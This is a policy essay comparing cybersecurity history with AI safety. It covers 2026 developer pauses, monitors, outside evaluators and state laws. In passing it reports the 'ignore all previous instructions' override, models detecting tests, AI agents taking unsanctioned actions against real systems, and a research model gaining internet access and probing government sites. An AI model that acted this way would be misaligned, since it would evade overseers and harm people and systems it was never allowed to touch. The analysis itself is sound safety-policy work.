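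Probably nobody in 1988 knew what security design the government should require. Even in 2005, the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee thought that nobody knew how to build a network with lasting security. Strong encryption would have helped, but it was slow on the computers of the time, and the United States restricted its export until about 2000. The government could have paid for more research after the Morris worm, but it could not have required a secure design because none existed.

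Very reliable software was possible but expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduced its errors to about 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or four in total. Ordinary software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, so a typical program of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000. At NASA's rate of $75 per line per year, an operating system of ten million lines would cost $750 million a year, and customers in the 1990s would not pay much for security.

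A stricter internet might also have grown more slowly or lost out to a less strict rival. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the early design made the network's benefits possible. The highest estimate of the worm's damage was about $10 million, which could not have justified a redesign. Justifying one would have required correctly predicting how much the world would come to depend on the internet.

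Engineers could still improve security after the early internet was built. In the mid-1990s, they added encryption for web pages on top of the existing network, and it now protects most browsing. Early action would probably have made the internet safer and later repairs cheaper, but it would not have produced a secure internet.

The danger of locking in a bad design is different in AI because developers replace their models every few months. A flaw in one model need not last, but a flawed method can outlive many models. Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned from a vast amount of text, which Williams-King and colleagues compare to adding security to a finished network. Language models also have no strict boundary between the developer's instructions and the text that users supply. According to the same paper, users could override OpenAI's instructions for 22 months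 by asking the model to "ignore all previous instructions", even though the company released several new models in that time. Published weights are even more permanent because nobody can recall every copy.

### Six features compared

The table compares the two fields on features that affect how much effort people make or how much is needed. The last column gives the outlook for AI safety relative to the cybersecurity record.

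| Feature | Cybersecurity | AI safety | Outlook for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Often customers and strangers | Often strangers, and the worst losses could exceed what a developer can pay | Similar or worse |
| How visible failures are | Victims often conceal them | Developers see many failures first and largely decide what to publish | Similar |
| How many must change | Millions of organisations | A few companies, for the most advanced models | Better |
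| Whether an adversary adapts | Yes | Yes, and a model might itself evade safeguards | Worse |
| Whether testing before release is possible | Partly | Partly, though models may recognise tests | Slightly better |
| Whether one failure could be irreversible | Rarely | Possibly | Worse |

AI safety's clearest advantage over cybersecurity is that only a few companies have to act. The owners of hundreds of thousands of machines had to act to stop WannaCry, whereas one developer can change how it trains and tests all its new models. A small group of companies can also more easily assure each other that they will take precautions, which matters if each would do so only when its rivals did. The leading companies have signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

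Competition still works against safety effort. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic based this decision on what would happen if one developer paused alone. The advantage of having few developers also disappears once a comparable model is free to download.

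Bommasani and colleagues named isolated testing as another way in which AI differs from the early internet, but events have since weakened that point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases in ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Those tests were evidently not isolated enough. Models can also often detect that they are being tested. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to malware that checks whether it is running on a security researcher's simulated computer and, if so, does nothing suspicious. A clean test result is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

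The AI Security Institute and two developers were more open than most victims of computer attacks in publishing their accounts of such events, but they did so voluntarily. Aviation has learned a great deal from near misses, yet California's AI law does not require reporting them, according to an analysis cited by Schwab and colleagues.

AI developers, like other firms, do not pay for all the harm they cause, and bankruptcy limits what they can lose. A developer therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it.

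Organisational failings are another reason to think the two fields are alike. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) studies past disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion, and finds that people often knew about the hazard but did not act because of money, rushed schedules or poor communication. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a system on its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways and Boeing had not told pilots about the system. Kroll and colleagues see the same pressures throughout the information technology industry.

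Their method favours this result because a study of disasters leaves out the hazards that organisations noticed and fixed. Bommasani and colleagues add some cases, such as seat belts and building codes, in which rules worked without stifling the industry. Choosing cybersecurity as the only precedent for AI makes a gloomy forecast more likely.

### Reducing attacks or allowing none

The possibility of an irreversible failure could matter more than everything else in the table. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety must make sure that none succeeds.

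Yampolskiy and Spellchecker apply this standard only to general AI, which could do any kind of intellectual work, and above all to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They consider failures of narrower systems no worse than ordinary security failures, from which the victim usually recovers. A superintelligent system that escaped control might leave nobody able to try again. They also believe that every security system eventually fails, so they doubt anyone can meet their standard.

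If they are right, the history of cybersecurity is too encouraging a guide to AI safety, because cybersecurity improved by learning from repeated failures, which would be useless against a failure that could happen only once. Microsoft was able to improve Windows after several worms because it survived them. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, the firm's best choice left it with a 24 per cent risk of a breach. A company that can recover from a breach can tolerate that risk, but it would be absurd to accept the same risk of a catastrophe that would end everything.

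The weakest step in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's argument is treating control of a superintelligence as all or nothing. An AI system could do serious damage and still be stopped, and the incidents of 2026 gave developers a warning and time to react. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself. They argue that risk comes from how technology, people and institutions interact, and that existing safety engineering methods apply.

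How well minor AI incidents prepare developers for a major one depends largely on whether the two are alike. If dangerous models make clumsy attempts first, developers can learn from them, as engineers in other fields have learned from small failures, but minor incidents would be poor preparation for a model that behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed. The incidents so far cannot show which to expect, because they involved models that people could switch off.

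The prospect of catastrophe can also increase effort before anything has gone wrong. Fear of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" did little to help a cybersecurity bill pass the US Senate in 2012, but concern about future AI has already created the field of AI safety research.

### How fast AI safety effort is growing

In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought about 100 people worldwide worked fully on AI safety, compared with about 10,000 scientists trying to make machines more intelligent. By 2025 AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work.

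| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at AI safety organisations | About 300, 2022 | About 600, 2025 | 26% |
| AI safety papers at three leading AI conferences | 9, 2019 | 744, 2025 | 109% |
| Giving by the main AI safety funders | About $570 million, 2025 | About $1.85 billion expected, 2026 | 227% |
| Recorded AI incidents | 233, 2024 | 362, 2025 | 55% |

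The staff figures are estimates based on organisations' websites and leave out many academics. They include only 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, which is almost certainly too few. The count of papers comes from an AI model that read titles and abstracts. Conferences accepted far more papers of every kind over those years, but the share on safety also rose, from 0.3 to 6.1 per cent, and is 8.3 per cent so far in 2026.

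The funding totals add up the figures for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total, but the $1 billion is what it intends to spend on catastrophic risks in general. The 2026 grants listed or named in the bulletin by 1 November came to a little over $500 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, had not published a list of its grants. Funding may therefore come closer to doubling than tripling in 2026. The totals omit what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety.

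Schwab and colleagues take their incident figures from the AI Incident Database. These figures depend on what the press reports and how many people use AI, so they measure danger no better than the early counts of computer viruses did.

Even the lower estimates of AI safety's growth are well above the 8 to 10 per cent a year recorded for cybersecurity. But this comparison favours AI safety, because small fields can double easily and the cybersecurity figures start in 2012 or later, when that field was already large. It would be fairer to compare AI safety with cybersecurity in the years after the worm, but nobody has consistent data for that period. The closest figure is the 2005 estimate, 17 years after the worm, of fewer than 250 academic cybersecurity specialists in the United States. The National Science Foundation's cybersecurity budget was then $76 million. Expected giving to AI safety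 in 2026 is about 14 times that after adjusting for inflation, although the Foundation was only one of several sources of cybersecurity funding.

### What developers changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, there was an early test of how AI companies react to their own failures. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's own models had played a part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

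OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and its existing policy called for a pause at the Critical level. The attack probably sped up work the company had already planned, as with Microsoft and the worms of 2001.

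Some of that work was preventive. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from each other, removed unnecessary permissions, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. Other measures dealt with response. Automated monitors now check for signs of unauthorised access or data theft, and staff are expected to stop an activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which is a serious commitment but a much smaller share of the company's total computing spending.

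OpenAI paused training on 20 September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A research model had gained limited internet access, which the August controls should have made harder. Perhaps OpenAI had not finished installing those controls, or perhaps its closer monitoring caught something it would previously have missed. If closer monitoring is the explanation, a rise in reported incidents could be a sign of progress.

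This pause led to more basic changes. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs a review before staff can use it outside research and another before release. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds. The first two measures are preventive and the last is a response. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the pause, proposed that no frontier training run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. The company would eventually like these documents to become safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the nuclear and aviation industries use. That would be preventive work that software vendors in the 1990s never had to do.

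OpenAI therefore did more than repair the damage from its incidents. But the company set the requirements and can change them, and it checks most of the work itself. It is rewriting the policy that called for the August pause, and Axios points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping development.

### Outside evaluators

Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, much the same access as its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before they publish. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, in November.

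Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and whatever authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, with whom they share an office building. Financial auditors would have to declare such ties and perhaps withdraw.

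The comparison between AI evaluators such as METR and bank supervisors is weak because supervisors have legal authority. CERT/CC, which began with five staff and no authority over anyone, is a closer match. METR can still embarrass a company by publishing its findings, as the Cyber Safety Review Board embarrassed Microsoft. Evaluators do preventive work if their findings change how a company trains or releases a model, but they are closer to a response team if they mainly investigate what has already gone wrong.

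### Three state laws

California already requires published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 15 days. New York will also require published frameworks when its law takes effect in January 2027, but its reporting deadline will be 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time and will add a yearly independent audit from 2028.

Reporting duties concern the response to incidents. The published frameworks concern prevention, but the laws largely let each developer decide what its framework requires. The laws have had some effect. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit the requirements in California and the European Union. But a company can comply with a duty to publish by describing what it already does, much as firms could comply with California's breach notification law by sending letters. The Illinois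 audits are more promising because someone outside the company will check whether it keeps its commitments.

California and New York adopted these laws in 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026, and Illinois was already considering a bill. Expert warnings and political campaigns were enough to get the laws passed, whereas binding rules for pipelines came only after an attack.

The law is weaker elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no leading AI developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were legally binding. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions requires a developer to evaluate its models.

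### Fast growth and neglected problems

The optimistic case is that AI safety does not need a disaster to grow. It has gained researchers, money and laws faster than cybersecurity appears to have at a similar age, and the few companies whose decisions matter most are under close scrutiny. Funding may also keep rising, since *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, projects $6.84 billion a year for AI safety in its central case, several times the 2026 figure.

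Total effort can grow without the most important problems getting attention. Much of cybersecurity's early growth went into removing viruses rather than fixing the flaws they used. AI safety research may have a similar imbalance. From 2019 to 2026, the three leading conferences accepted 2,328 safety papers. Almost three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to train them to behave as intended, how to make them resist hostile input, or how to find weaknesses by attacking them. Only 34 were about models that scheme or deceive, and nine were about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

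Those numbers overstate the neglect, because researchers on newer topics often publish online and never submit to these conferences. A few good papers can also be enough to settle a subject. Still, safety research on training and resistance to attack also makes a product easier to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to fund it. Research on controlling a model that is working against its owners has had less commercial value, though OpenAI's experience in 2026 may be changing that.

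The same companies are also becoming the source of much of the money. The $6.84 billion projection relies on two fortunes, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. TNW, a technology news site, observes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how highly investors value AI companies. A fall in these companies' share prices would shrink their critics' budgets, and could happen when the companies were also looking for savings.
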